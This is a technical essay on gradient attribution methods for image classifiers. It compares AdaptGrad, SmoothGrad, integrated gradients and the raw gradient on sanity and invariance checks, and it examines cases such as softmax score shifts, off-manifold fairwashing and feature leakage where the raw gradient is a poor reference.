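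AdaptGrad changes only the noise, so it should score about as well as SmoothGrad and the raw gradient on both checks. The team ran the checks to test this.

### How AdaptGrad sets the noise width

SmoothGrad usually sets the width of its noise by multiplying the range of pixel values by a constant such as 0.2. *SmoothGrad* chose its recommended widths by inspecting maps, because there was no accepted numerical measure of map quality. When pixel values range from 0 to 1, this noise gives a black pixel a negative brightness in half of the noisy copies. The network was never trained on negative brightness, so its gradient there may be arbitrary. *AdaptGrad* treats these gradients as extra noise that SmoothGrad introduces.

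Let $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ be the limits of the valid range. With noise of width $\sigma$, pixel $i$ leaves the range with probability

$$1-\frac12\left[\operatorname{erf}\!\Big(\frac{x_{\max}-x_i}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\Big)-\operatorname{erf}\!\Big(\frac{x_{\min}-x_i}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\Big)\right],$$

where erf, the error function, measures areas under the normal curve. AdaptGrad replaces the common width with

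$$\sigma_i=\frac{\min\big(|x_i-x_{\min}|,\,|x_i-x_{\max}|\big)}{\sqrt2\;\operatorname{erf}^{-1}\!\big(\tfrac{1+c}{2}\big)}.$$

The numerator is the distance from the pixel's value to the nearer limit, and $c$ is a confidence level, usually 0.95. At that level the denominator is 2.24, so the noise width is about 0.45 times the distance.

The stated aim is to keep the probability of leaving the range below $1-c$, here 5%, but the formula is stricter. A pixel crosses its nearer limit with probability $(1-c)/4$, or 1.25%. A pixel exactly in the middle can cross either limit, so its total probability of leaving the range is 2.5%.

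| Pixel value | SmoothGrad width | Share of copies out of range | AdaptGrad width | Share of copies out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 31% | 0.045 | 1.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 6.7% | 0.134 | 1.25% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.223 | 2.5% |

AdaptGrad therefore adds much less noise near the limits but slightly more in the middle. Its guarantee also covers only one pixel at a time, so each noisy copy of a colour photograph with 150,528 values, none at a limit, would still contain roughly 1,900 to 3,800 invalid values. Clipping values at the limit would remove these, but according to an online summary of *AdaptGrad*, this worked less well than adapting the width of the noise.

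The summary also reports that AdaptGrad needed about 10 samples for a clear reduction in noise, compared with 50 to 70 for SmoothGrad. Narrower noise alone could produce this result. In the example with one kink, the sampling error at $\sigma=0.05$ was a third of the error at $\sigma=0.2$ for the same number of samples.

Keeping pixel values within the valid range may not achieve much. A photograph covered in random speckle can have only valid pixel values and still look like nothing the network saw in training. AdaptGrad's theory treats every combination of valid pixel values as a valid image, but real photographs occupy a tiny part of that space.

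The evidence that out-of-range values cause the noise in attribution maps has a similar weakness. Noise was measured by sparseness, using the Gini index, which is high when a few pixels have most of the attribution. Lower sparseness was taken to mean more noise, and it went with more out-of-range sampling. But adding wider noise to the input pushes more values out of range and also blurs the model more, so the correlation doesn't show which of these lowers sparseness. Sparseness is also a questionable measure of noise. On VGG-16 it was 0.574 for AdaptGrad, 0.558 for the raw gradient and 0.529 for SmoothGrad, which would make SmoothGrad's maps noisier than the raw ones.

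Adapting the width also has a theoretical drawback. Sarpong and Commey point out that signed SmoothGrad is the gradient of a blurred model, so it has whatever axiomatic properties that gradient has. AdaptGrad blurs the model differently for each input. For $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2x_2$, SmoothGrad approaches $(2x_1x_2,\;x_1^2+\sigma^2)$, which is the gradient of $x_1^2x_2+\sigma^2x_2$. AdaptGrad approaches $(2x_1x_2,\;x_1^2+\sigma_1^2)$. Because $\sigma_1$ varies with $x_1$, no single function has this gradient everywhere. Properties that involve two different inputs therefore need a separate proof for AdaptGrad.

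### The scores on MNIST

The team ran both checks on MNIST digits, using a network with 200 hidden units and ten outputs. Both checks use rank correlation. The consistency check uses a randomized network, and the invariance check shifts all the images by a constant. A method's relative gap is its score minus the raw gradient's score, divided by the raw gradient's score. The conference figures below come from the summary.

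| Check | Version | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | AdaptGrad | SmoothGrad's gap | AdaptGrad's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (lower is better) | First | 0.0209 | 0.0189 | 0.0203 | −9.6% | −2.9% |
| Consistency (lower is better) | Conference | 0.02076 | 0.01911 | 0.02024 | −7.9% | −2.5% |
| Invariance (higher is better) | First | 0.3483 | 0.3625 | 0.3480 | +4.1% | −0.1% |
| Invariance (higher is better) | Conference | 0.3483 | 0.3613 | 0.3484 | +3.7% | +0.03% |

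SmoothGrad has the best score on both checks. AdaptGrad scores between the raw gradient and SmoothGrad on consistency, and almost the same as the raw gradient on invariance. AdaptGrad's first-version scores are 7.4% worse than SmoothGrad's on consistency and 4.0% worse on invariance.

A higher invariance score is better, since a higher correlation means that the constant shift changed the map less. The summary has this direction wrong when it marks lower scores as better and calls AdaptGrad more stable than SmoothGrad under the shift.

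In the first version, the team judged the scores to be in a "normal range" but didn't define that range, so a reader cannot tell what score would have counted as an "aberrant deviation". If the normal range is the interval between the two baseline methods' scores, AdaptGrad's invariance score was just outside it in the first version and just inside it in the conference version.

The raw gradient involves no random sampling, and its invariance score is identical in both versions, so the team may have kept the same networks and drawn new noise. Between versions, AdaptGrad's score moved by 0.0004 and SmoothGrad's by 0.0012. AdaptGrad's score was only 0.0003 from the raw gradient's in the first version, so its small change was enough to move it to the other side.

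Percentages also make the consistency gaps look larger than they are. SmoothGrad's gap of 9.6% amounts to 0.0020 on a scale from −1 to 1, whereas its invariance gap of 4.1% amounts to 0.0142. All three consistency scores are close to zero, the value for unrelated maps, so a tiny difference becomes a large percentage. A difference between 0.019 and 0.021 is no reason to think that one method depends more on the learned weights than another. Testing whether any of these gaps exceeds chance would require control networks.

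MNIST is also an easy test for AdaptGrad, because most pixels in a digit image are black and AdaptGrad adds no noise to black or fully white pixels. The total noise reaching a hidden unit determines how often its ReLU switches on or off. Suppose the unit's weights all have the same size $w$, and a digit is 80% black, 10% white and 10% evenly spread shades of grey. SmoothGrad's noise then has a standard deviation of $5.6w$ at the hidden unit, and AdaptGrad's about $1.1w$. With about a fifth of the noise, AdaptGrad should stay near the raw gradient on MNIST, and a photograph with few extreme pixel values would be a harder test.

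### Fifteen smoothing methods from the same group

Four of the five AdaptGrad researchers had already run both checks in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing*, also on MNIST with a network of the same design. In that paper, Zhou and colleagues compared 15 smoothing methods, which combined five noise distributions with three ways of using the noise: SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad (2022) and FusionGrad (2022).

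NoiseGrad leaves the input alone and adds noise to the network. It multiplies each of the network's parameters $\theta$ by a random number close to 1 and averages the gradient over $M$ such copies of the network:

$$A_{\text{NG}}(f,x)=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla_x f_c(x;\theta\odot\eta_j),\qquad \eta_j\sim\mathcal N(1,\sigma^2I).$$

In a network without kinks, made only of linear layers, the random factors would average out and leave the raw gradient. FusionGrad adds noise to the input and the parameters together:

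$$A_{\text{FG}}(f,x)=\frac1{MN}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x f_c(x+\varepsilon_i;\theta\odot\eta_j).$$

According to *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, the success of methods that average gradients suggests that the useful directions in a gradient are clearer in local averages than at a single point. Averaging takes a lot of computation, however. With the recommended 50 samples each of input noise and parameter noise, a FusionGrad map needs 2,500 gradients. Zhou and colleagues report that methods with parameter noise took three to four minutes per image on average, so they used 1,000 images instead of a whole dataset.

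The noise distributions are the usual Gaussian and four alternatives, which they call Poisson, hyperbolic, sigmoid and rectangular kernels. These are the scores on MNIST, where the raw gradient had a consistency of 0.02811 and an invariance of 0.5016:

| Check and method | Gaussian | Poisson | Hyperbolic | Sigmoid | Rectangular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, SmoothGrad | 0.03234 | 0.03031 | 0.03214 | 0.03238 | 0.03211 |
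| Consistency, NoiseGrad | 0.02817 | 0.02759 | 0.02821 | 0.02826 | 0.02814 |
| Consistency, FusionGrad | 0.03070 | 0.02881 | 0.03082 | 0.03065 | 0.03069 |
| Invariance, SmoothGrad | 0.5921 | 0.5947 | 0.5966 | 0.5921 | 0.5972 |
| Invariance, NoiseGrad | 0.5031 | 0.5056 | 0.5030 | 0.5031 | 0.5034 |
| Invariance, FusionGrad | 0.5380 | 0.2805 | 0.5386 | 0.5382 | 0.5392 |

Ordinary SmoothGrad, which uses the Gaussian kernel, scored 15% worse than the raw gradient on consistency, but 8% to 10% better in the AdaptGrad experiment. Since the order of these two baselines reversed between two experiments by the same group, the order of three methods in a single experiment is weak evidence about any of them.

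Each consistency score is an average over two ways of normalizing the maps, probably with and without their signs, as in the 2018 study. A score of 0.03 could therefore come from a correlation of 0 with signs and 0.06 without them.

The noise width accounts for part of SmoothGrad's gap. Ye and Farnia had left its effect on the two checks open, but Zhou and colleagues had already tried three widths:

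| Noise width as a share of the pixel range | Consistency | Gap from the raw gradient | Invariance | Gap from the raw gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03084 | +9.7% | 0.5217 | +4.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.03157 | +12.3% | 0.5584 | +11.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.03217 | +14.4% | 0.5922 | +18.1% |

Wider noise made the two networks' maps more alike in both checks, which counts as worse for consistency and better for invariance. A method with SmoothGrad's formula and narrower noise would score between SmoothGrad and the raw gradient on both. AdaptGrad's lower noise would therefore roughly explain its position in the earlier table, whether or not staying in the valid range also helps.

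The only outlier in the MNIST table is the invariance of FusionGrad with a Poisson kernel, which at 0.2805 is 44% below the raw gradient's. The method's consistency, 0.02881, is unremarkable. An unstable method can produce this combination because noise lowers both scores.

The Poisson kernel has the density $1/(\pi(1+t^2))$, which is the Cauchy distribution, and occasionally produces enormous values. If 95% of the noise falls within a distance $r$ of zero, about 0.5% falls beyond $10r$, or around four of the 784 pixels in each noisy copy of a digit. Noise on the input does limited harm because the gradient of a ReLU network stays bounded however far the input moves. But the gradient grows with the network's weights, so it has no finite average when this noise is added to them, and taking more samples does not make the map converge.

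This can't be the whole explanation, since NoiseGrad with the same kernel scores 0.5056. The collapse occurs only with both kinds of noise together. Zhou and colleagues attribute the kernel's unusual behaviour to its shape but don't examine this case. They warn that FusionGrad causes numerical errors in large networks, and they dropped its results for an Inception network because too many gradients were invalid.

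Two of the five kernels differ only in scale. The sigmoid kernel, $e^t/(1+e^t)^2$, is the hyperbolic kernel, $1/(2\cosh^2t)$, stretched horizontally by a factor of two. The paper's rule removes this difference by setting each kernel's width so that a fixed share of the noise falls within a given distance. (The printed width formula for the hyperbolic kernel has an arctangent where the rule gives an inverse hyperbolic tangent, probably a misprint.) Any difference between the two kernels' scores should therefore come from chance. For SmoothGrad on MNIST, the difference is 0.0002 on consistency and 0.0045 on invariance.

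On CIFAR10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, chance has a larger effect. With a small convolutional network, the raw gradient scored 0.01567 on consistency and 0.02622 on invariance.

| Check and method | Gaussian | Poisson | Hyperbolic | Sigmoid | Rectangular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, SmoothGrad | 0.01721 | 0.02042 | 0.01833 | 0.01745 | 0.01660 |
| Consistency, NoiseGrad | 0.01691 | 0.01679 | 0.01722 | 0.01647 | 0.01677 |
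| Consistency, FusionGrad | 0.01574 | 0.01838 | 0.01558 | 0.01743 | 0.01635 |
| Invariance, SmoothGrad | 0.02951 | 0.07720 | 0.03096 | 0.02959 | 0.03022 |
| Invariance, NoiseGrad | 0.02720 | 0.02077 | 0.02760 | 0.02745 | 0.02739 |
| Invariance, FusionGrad | 0.02509 | 0.02111 | 0.02604 | 0.02484 | 0.02600 |

With FusionGrad, the consistency score is 0.6% below the raw gradient's for the hyperbolic kernel and 11.2% above it for the sigmoid kernel. If these are two runs of the same method, chance alone can produce a relative gap as large as the one between SmoothGrad and the raw gradient in the AdaptGrad experiment, at least on this network.

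Every invariance score on CIFAR10 is below 0.08. The raw gradient's is only 0.011 above its consistency score, so its maps that should be identical are hardly more alike than those that should be unrelated. A method that produced unrelated maps would score around 0 on invariance, just 0.026 below the raw gradient, so the check can barely detect a failure. Relative gaps are also misleading here. SmoothGrad with a Poisson kernel scores nearly three times as high as the raw gradient, but its maps are still almost unrelated.

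The paper's remaining results have a simpler problem with baselines. They measure localization, the share of a map's five highest pixels that fall inside a box around the labelled object. The main results give 0.704 for ordinary SmoothGrad and 0.6405 for the raw gradient. The detailed figures show that SmoothGrad's score is averaged over three networks and the raw gradient's over only two, omitting the one on which it did best. Over all three, the raw gradient averages 0.681, which reduces the gap from 0.064 to 0.023. SmoothGrad beats the raw gradient on only one of the three networks.

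### Why the raw gradient scores only 0.35 on invariance

When the first layer's biases exactly cancel a constant shift in the input, the raw gradient maps for the original and shifted images are identical, so their rank correlation is 1. The correlation in the AdaptGrad experiment was 0.3483. Rounding error is far too small to explain this difference. The most likely cause is that the team trained a second network on the shifted images instead of adjusting the first one.

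Two passages in the 2024 paper support this reading. Zhou and colleagues say the check uses constant offsets "in datasets with the same model architecture", which suggests two networks that share a design but not weights. They also suspect that the invariance scores on CIFAR10 are low because the network's accuracy is only 59%. Accuracy would be irrelevant if they had cancelled the shift exactly, because the cancellation works for any weights, even random ones.

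The results at different noise widths support the same conclusion. Wider noise raised SmoothGrad's score from 0.52 to 0.59. If cancellation were exact, the score would be 1 at every width with shared noise samples, and wider noise would usually lower it with fresh samples. In Ye and Farnia's experiments, smoothing also made the maps of separately trained networks more similar.

Separate training is an inference, but it fits the evidence better than the alternative, which is that the team shifted the images and left a single network unchanged. In that case, the network's ReLUs would switch at different points and its gradients would change, but its predictions could change too. The result would then not be an invariance score, and the phrase about the same architecture would make little sense.

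Separate training changes the map even if both networks start with the same weights. At each training step, the change to a first-layer weight is proportional to the value of its pixel. A black pixel is 0 in the original encoding, so its weights do not change. If the shift subtracts 1, the pixel is −1 and its weights change at nearly every step. Pixels in the corners of MNIST images are black in practically every picture, so their weights stay close to their random starting values in the network trained on the original encoding. The raw gradient at those pixels reflects these starting values, and rank correlation counts the corner pixels as much as the pixels of the digit.

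The low accuracy that Zhou and colleagues attribute to CIFAR10 may contribute, since two inaccurate networks can disagree about many images, but it is probably not the main reason. When Ye and Farnia compared ImageNet networks trained on separate halves of the data, most of the highest-scoring pixels also differed between the networks.

If this explanation is right, 0.3483 measures how similar the raw gradients of two trained networks are, and is not evidence against the raw gradient as a method. SmoothGrad's 4% advantage then means that smoothing hides a little of the difference between the networks. A method that describes two different networks accurately should return different maps, so it should score below 1.

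The raw gradient's score also varies between experiments. With the same dataset and network design, it was 0.3483 in the AdaptGrad paper and 0.5016 in the older paper. The 0.153 difference is more than ten times the largest invariance gap in the AdaptGrad experiment. AdaptGrad's score of 0.348 matches the raw gradient's in the same experiment, but would make AdaptGrad look seriously defective if compared with SmoothGrad's 0.592 from the older paper.

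### AdaptGrad under an exactly compensated shift

The exact test would give a clearer answer for AdaptGrad, and most of that answer follows from the method's formula. If every pixel and the limits $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ shift by the same amount, the distances to the limits stay the same, and so do the noise widths. With the same random draws, the adjusted network's gradient matches the original's at every noisy copy, so AdaptGrad passes with a score of 1, as the raw gradient and SmoothGrad do.

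The result changes if the data shift to the range from −1 to 0 but the limits stay at 0 and 1. A black pixel, now −1, is then 1 away from the nearer limit, so its noise width rises from 0 to 0.45. Leaving the reference input of integrated gradients at zero after such a shift is the same mistake.

A patterned shift changes the noise even if the program updates the limits. Suppose the shift is a picture of a cat with values from −0.3 to 0.3, as in the experiment by Kindermans and colleagues, and the limits of the whole dataset widen to −0.3 and 1.3. A black pixel gets no noise where the cat has the value −0.3, because it is still at a limit, but it gets noise of width 0.13 where the cat has the value 0, because it is now 0.3 from the nearer limit. The noise therefore follows the pattern of the cat, although the predictions on the original and shifted images are the same.

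The cat should be much fainter in AdaptGrad's map than in that of gradient times input, because AdaptGrad never multiplies the gradient by the shifted image. The cat can affect the map only through the ReLUs that the noise switches on or off. Giving each pixel its own limits, and moving them with the shift, removes the effect. SmoothGrad needs a smaller correction, which is to keep the common noise width at its original value of 0.2. Its usual rule would raise the width to 0.32 because the dataset's range has grown from 1 to 1.6.

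## Cases in which the raw gradient is a poor reference

AdaptGrad's scores were close to the raw gradient's on both checks, which is reassuring only if the raw gradient is a good reference. It can be a poor one when the class score is flat around the input, when gradients change but every prediction stays the same, or when large gradients fall on pixels that the network does not use. In such cases, a method that differs from the raw gradient may be correcting an error.

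### A flat class score

The score of the network $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ levels off at 1 once $x$ reaches 1. At $x=2$ the raw gradient is 0, while integrated gradients with reference input 0 gives 1, the whole change in the score. This deviation from the raw gradient is an improvement for anyone who wants to know where the score came from.

SmoothGrad does not help here. With noise of width 0.2, almost every noisy copy of $x=2$ stays on the flat part, so the average gradient is also 0. Even with a width of 1, only 16% of the copies fall below $x=1$, and SmoothGrad gives 0.16. A method that returns the correct value of 1 would therefore look abnormal beside both the raw gradient and SmoothGrad.

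Sundararajan and colleagues turned the example into an axiom called sensitivity. If the input and the reference input differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. The raw gradient violates this axiom, but it satisfies a companion axiom that requires zero attribution for any feature the function ignores. Sarpong and Commey point out that a near-zero gradient can therefore mean either that the feature is irrelevant or that it has already had its effect on the score.

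Researchers still disagree about how much this matters. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) argues that gradients are linear approximations of a nonlinear process and can fail completely to reflect the size of an input's contribution. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses the raw gradient to measure sensitivity rather than contribution. Weather forecasters have long calculated how a small change in today's conditions would alter a forecast, and the raw gradient is the same quantity for a neural network. A researcher can test the gradient by, for instance, deepening a low-pressure system in the input and checking whether the predicted winds strengthen. As a measure of sensitivity, 0 is correct at $x=2$ because a small change in $x$ has no effect on the score.

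Tests on real networks suggest that integrated gradients often, but not always, improves on the raw gradient. These tests build on ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Sara Hooker and three colleagues introduced. ROAR deletes the highest-scoring pixels from every image and trains a new network on what remains. A large drop in accuracy counts in the method's favour. Many popular methods did no better than random maps on this test.

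*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin et al., 2025) traces part of that result to negative attributions. Suppose a red patch appears in images of two classes, A and B, but is stronger evidence for B. ROAR deletes the patch from images of B, where its score is positive, but leaves it in images of A, where its score is negative. The patch then occurs only in images of A, so the retrained network can recognize A from the patch alone.

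Cai and colleagues therefore kept the highest-scoring pixels instead of deleting them. Integrated gradients then consistently beat SmoothGrad and the raw gradient on MNIST, CIFAR10 and STL10, another set of small photographs. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, methods with a reference input generally did better than those without one. But on the transformer SwinT, integrated gradients was hardly better than random. The comparison also somewhat favours integrated gradients, because it replaces deleted pixels with the same value that the method uses as its reference.

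One proposed explanation for the collapse on SwinT is a long flat stretch on the line from the reference input, where most of the sampled gradients are close to zero. Another is cancellation. For $f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1-x_2)^2$ at $(1,1)$, integrated gradients from $(0,0)$ gives both features 0, although changing either one alone would change the score. The raw gradient is also $(0,0)$, so the two methods agree exactly even though neither shows that the features matter.

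One suggested remedy is to average over paths other than the straight line, but in this example that works only if the average uses absolute values. The path through $(1,0)$ gives attributions of 1 and −1, and the path through $(0,1)$ gives −1 and 1, so the signed average is zero for each feature. Any method will give both features zero here if its attributions must add up to the change in the score, which is 0, and it treats interchangeable features alike.

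Other tests rank the alternatives differently. In one comparison in *Playing the network backward*, the highest-scoring pixel fell on the labelled object in 56% of cases for the raw gradient, 64% for integrated gradients and 79% for SmoothGrad. The raw gradient came last of the three on every measure of localization and faithfulness in that comparison, but SmoothGrad came first instead of integrated gradients.

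### Class scores that change without changing the prediction

A classifier usually turns its class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_c=e^{f_c}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$. Adding the same amount to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same number and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the added amount can depend on the input. If $g(x)$ is any function and $\tilde f_c(x)=f_c(x)+g(x)$ for every class, all the probabilities stay the same, but

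$$\nabla\tilde f_c(x)=\nabla f_c(x)+\nabla g(x).$$

Since $g$ is arbitrary, so is the raw gradient of any single class score.

Take two classes with scores $f_A=2x_1$ and $f_B=x_2$, the input $(1,1)$, and $g=5x_2$.

| | Original | With $5x_2$ added to both scores |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of A and B | 2 and 1 | 7 and 6 |
| Probability of A | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Raw gradient of A's score | (2, 0) | (2, 5) |
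| Gradient of A's probability | (0.39, −0.20) | (0.39, −0.20) |

The addition moves $x_2$ from the bottom of the ranking to the top, although the two models give the same probabilities for every input. Even the original raw gradient is misleading about the prediction. It assigns $x_2$ a value of zero, but raising $x_2$ makes class A less likely by raising the score of B.

The gradient of a probability avoids the problem because it compares each class with the others:

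$$\nabla p_c=p_c\Big(\nabla f_c-\sum_j p_j\nabla f_j\Big).$$

Adding $\nabla g$ to every term inside the brackets changes the bracketed expression by $\nabla g-\sum_j p_j\nabla g$, which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1. The gradient of the usual training loss, $-\log p_c$, does not change either, for the same reason.

Probabilities have a different problem because they flatten out when the network is confident. With two classes, the gradient of $p_A$ is $p_A(1-p_A)$ times the gradient of $f_A-f_B$. At $p_A=0.999$ this factor is about 0.001, roughly 200 times smaller than in the table, and small irregularities in the network can outweigh the remaining signal. The gradient of the difference $f_A-f_B$, here $(2,-1)$, avoids both problems.

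SmoothGrad, gradient times input and integrated gradients usually start from the class score too, so the change affects all of them. In the example, each method's attribution goes from $(2,0)$ to $(2,5)$, with $(0,0)$ as the reference input for integrated gradients. Comparing these maps with the raw gradient would not reveal the change, because they would all still agree just as closely. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on a real classifier, VGG19. After the alteration, GradCAM maps computed from the scores highlighted the upper left corner of a football picture, while maps computed from the probabilities did not change.

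The raw gradient can also be a poor reference in networks that nobody has tampered with. The training loss depends on the scores only through the probabilities, so it does not determine $g$. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore asked why the gradients of ordinary networks show recognizable objects. They treat the class score as an implicit model, up to a constant, of what images of that class look like. The raw gradient then points towards a more typical image of the class, and they hypothesize that it looks sensible if this model resembles the real data.

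They tested the idea by training four versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had an extra training term, called score matching, that brings the implicit model closer to the data. Another had a term that pushes it away, and a third had a penalty on large gradients. To judge the implicit models, they started from random inputs, followed the gradient uphill, and used a separate classifier to identify the resulting pictures.

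| Network | Accuracy on real images | Generated pictures recognized as the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

Next, they replaced the lowest-scoring pixels in each image with the average pixel value and measured accuracy, which should barely fall if those pixels are unimportant. The networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty had the best maps. The network pushed away from the data had the worst, even though it classified real images more accurately than the score-matched network. Maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalty networks also identified the pixels least important to the ordinary network better than its own gradients did.

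That last result counts against treating a network's raw gradient as the standard for explaining it, but it does not prove that the borrowed maps describe the ordinary network. All four networks classify the same photographs, and a map that simply finds the object will usually give the background the lowest scores. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against explanations based on the gradients of class scores, except for networks trained in one of the two helpful ways.

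### Models that differ only where there are no data

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) shows another way to change a model's gradients without changing its predictions. This method can change even the gradients of the probabilities, because the original and modified models agree only on realistic inputs.

Their example is a bank that scores loan applications by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The raw gradient exposes the discrimination. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. For every real applicant, $0.4\times\text{income}-\text{taxes}$ is zero, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision.

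| | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient, original model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Raw gradient, altered model | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 |
| Either gradient, after projection | 0.9 | 0.086 | 0.034 |

Gender looks negligible in the altered model. The raw gradient is still a correct derivative of that model, but it describes applicants who earn more without paying more tax, and no such applicants exist.

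The last row shows the repair that Anders and colleagues propose, which keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which real data vary. This part is the same for both models. The repaired map is better for an auditor, even though it scores very badly for the altered model in the usual comparison with the raw gradient, because it replaces 400.1 with 0.086 and −1000 with 0.034.

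The general theorem assumes that realistic inputs vary in only $d$ independent directions out of $D$. The data then determine the gradient only in those $d$ directions. For any target map, some model matches the original model's outputs on all realistic inputs but has a raw gradient that differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most $d/D$, after both are suitably scaled. If images with 784 pixels varied in only 14 directions, the bound would be 0.018.

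To test this on images, Anders and colleagues trained altered networks on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR10. They trained each network to match the original network's outputs while producing a map in the shape of the number 42. The resulting maps had an SSIM of about 0.8 with the target, while accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single altered network changed the raw gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients at once. Projection largely removed the 42, but it requires an estimate of the directions in which images vary. This estimate took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR10, and for ImageNet it remained a computationally demanding open problem.

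The constant-shift test of Kindermans and colleagues cannot reveal this weakness because its two networks correspond at every possible input, realistic or not. The raw gradient passes the test only under this condition.

### Large gradients on pixels that the network does not use

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind most gradient heat maps, that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Their measure, DiffROAR, works as follows:

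1. Rank the pixels of every image by the absolute value of the raw gradient.
2. Make one dataset that keeps only the top $k$% of the pixels in each image and another that keeps only the bottom $k$%, with all other pixels set to zero.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each dataset and measure its accuracy on test images treated in the same way.
4. Subtract the accuracy for the bottom pixels from the accuracy for the top pixels.

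A random ranking scores 0 on average, and a negative score means the pixels with small gradients carry more usable information. The ranking ignores signs, so pixels with large negative gradients count as important, which avoids the leak that Cai and colleagues found in ROAR.

Ordinary fully connected networks scored above 0 on street-view house numbers but about the same as random rankings on Fashion MNIST for most values of $k$. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR10 and on ImageNet photographs sorted into ten groups, the score was negative whenever $k$ was below about 40%. Adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to mislead them, scored above 0 throughout. With $k=20$%, the scores of three further designs were:

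| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | about −5 points | about 15 points |
| Inception v3 | about 2 points | about 15 points |
| VGG-11 | about 1 point | about 15 points |

DiffROAR examines the original network only indirectly, since it relies on new networks learning the same features. Shah and colleagues acknowledged this and built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew what a network could use to identify the class. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other always contains the same square pattern. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

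Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Blacking out the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so they were using the digit. Yet the raw gradients highlighted both the digit and the pattern in the ordinary networks, and only the digit in the adversarially trained ones.

When the digit was always at the top, the ordinary networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues conclude that the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. They rule out leftover starting weights as the main cause of poor gradients because, on the four real datasets, the gradients before and after training were uncorrelated and those after training were at least ten times as large.

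A two-feature model shows how leakage can arise. Suppose that in every example one of the two features is 1 or −1, which gives the class, and the other is 0. The model $f=x_1+x_2$ classifies every example correctly, and its raw gradient is always $(1,1)$. For the input $(1,0)$, the gradient therefore weights both features equally, although only the first carries evidence. Shah and colleagues prove a similar result for an idealized, infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. Its gradient is equally large at every position where evidence can appear and zero at all other positions.

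In this small model, gradient times input returns $(1,0)$, which avoids the raw gradient's error, but only because the irrelevant feature is 0. In BlockMNIST, the square pattern contains bright pixels, and integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and an occlusion method all leaked as well. Comparing any of them with the raw gradient would not expose this shared fault.

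It is debatable whether leakage is an error in the gradient. Drawing part of a digit over the square pattern could change the score, and the gradient reflects this. Shah and colleagues accept that the behaviour seems natural in hindsight, but warn that someone looking at the heat map would probably conclude that the square pattern influenced the prediction.

The same method worked on adversarially trained networks, so the quality of a raw gradient map depends partly on the network. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) builds on this by combining adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. Such training can help someone building a new classifier, but not someone who needs to explain an existing one. The adversarially trained networks of Shah and colleagues were also less accurate on unaltered images.

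### Comparing check scores instead of maps

Mehrpanah and colleagues come close to treating the raw gradient as the truth, because their explanation gap is zero for the raw gradient by definition. The gap would also be zero for the bank's altered model. On their small ReLU network, the estimated gap was 0.104 for SmoothGrad, 0.090 for guided backpropagation and 0.007 for integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation was therefore slightly closer to the raw gradient than SmoothGrad, even though its maps barely depend on the class. The estimate compares only how grainy the maps are, but the result still shows that a small gap does not guarantee a sound method.

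Despite these objections, the raw gradient can still serve as a baseline method, because the comparison is between methods' check scores rather than their maps. In the flat example, if the input, the reference input and the network all shift together, the raw gradient stays at 0 and integrated gradients stays at 1. Their maps are completely different, but both methods pass the invariance check perfectly, so integrated gradients shows no abnormal deviation.

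Shah and colleagues criticize the raw gradient but still find it worth studying because it passes both randomization tests and many other methods are built from it. Their BlockMNIST results show that a method can pass both tests and still highlight the wrong half of an image.

Researchers have had a similar dispute over attention weights, which record how strongly a language model's internal steps draw on each word. Kim recounts that Jain and Wallace constructed very different attention weights that left predictions essentially unchanged, and that Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that whether attention weights count as an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. The raw gradient's usefulness also depends on the purpose, since it suits a forecaster who asks about small changes better than an auditor who asks what drove a decision.

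The raw gradient needs some care even as a source of comparison scores. Where the network's output is completely flat, the gradient map is all zeros, so rank correlation is undefined. If a change preserves the probabilities but not the class scores, the raw gradient of a score itself fails the invariance check. In that case, researchers should compute every method's map from the probabilities or from differences between scores. When a new method's map differs from the raw gradient's, a dataset with known relevant pixels, such as BlockMNIST, can help show whether the difference is an improvement.

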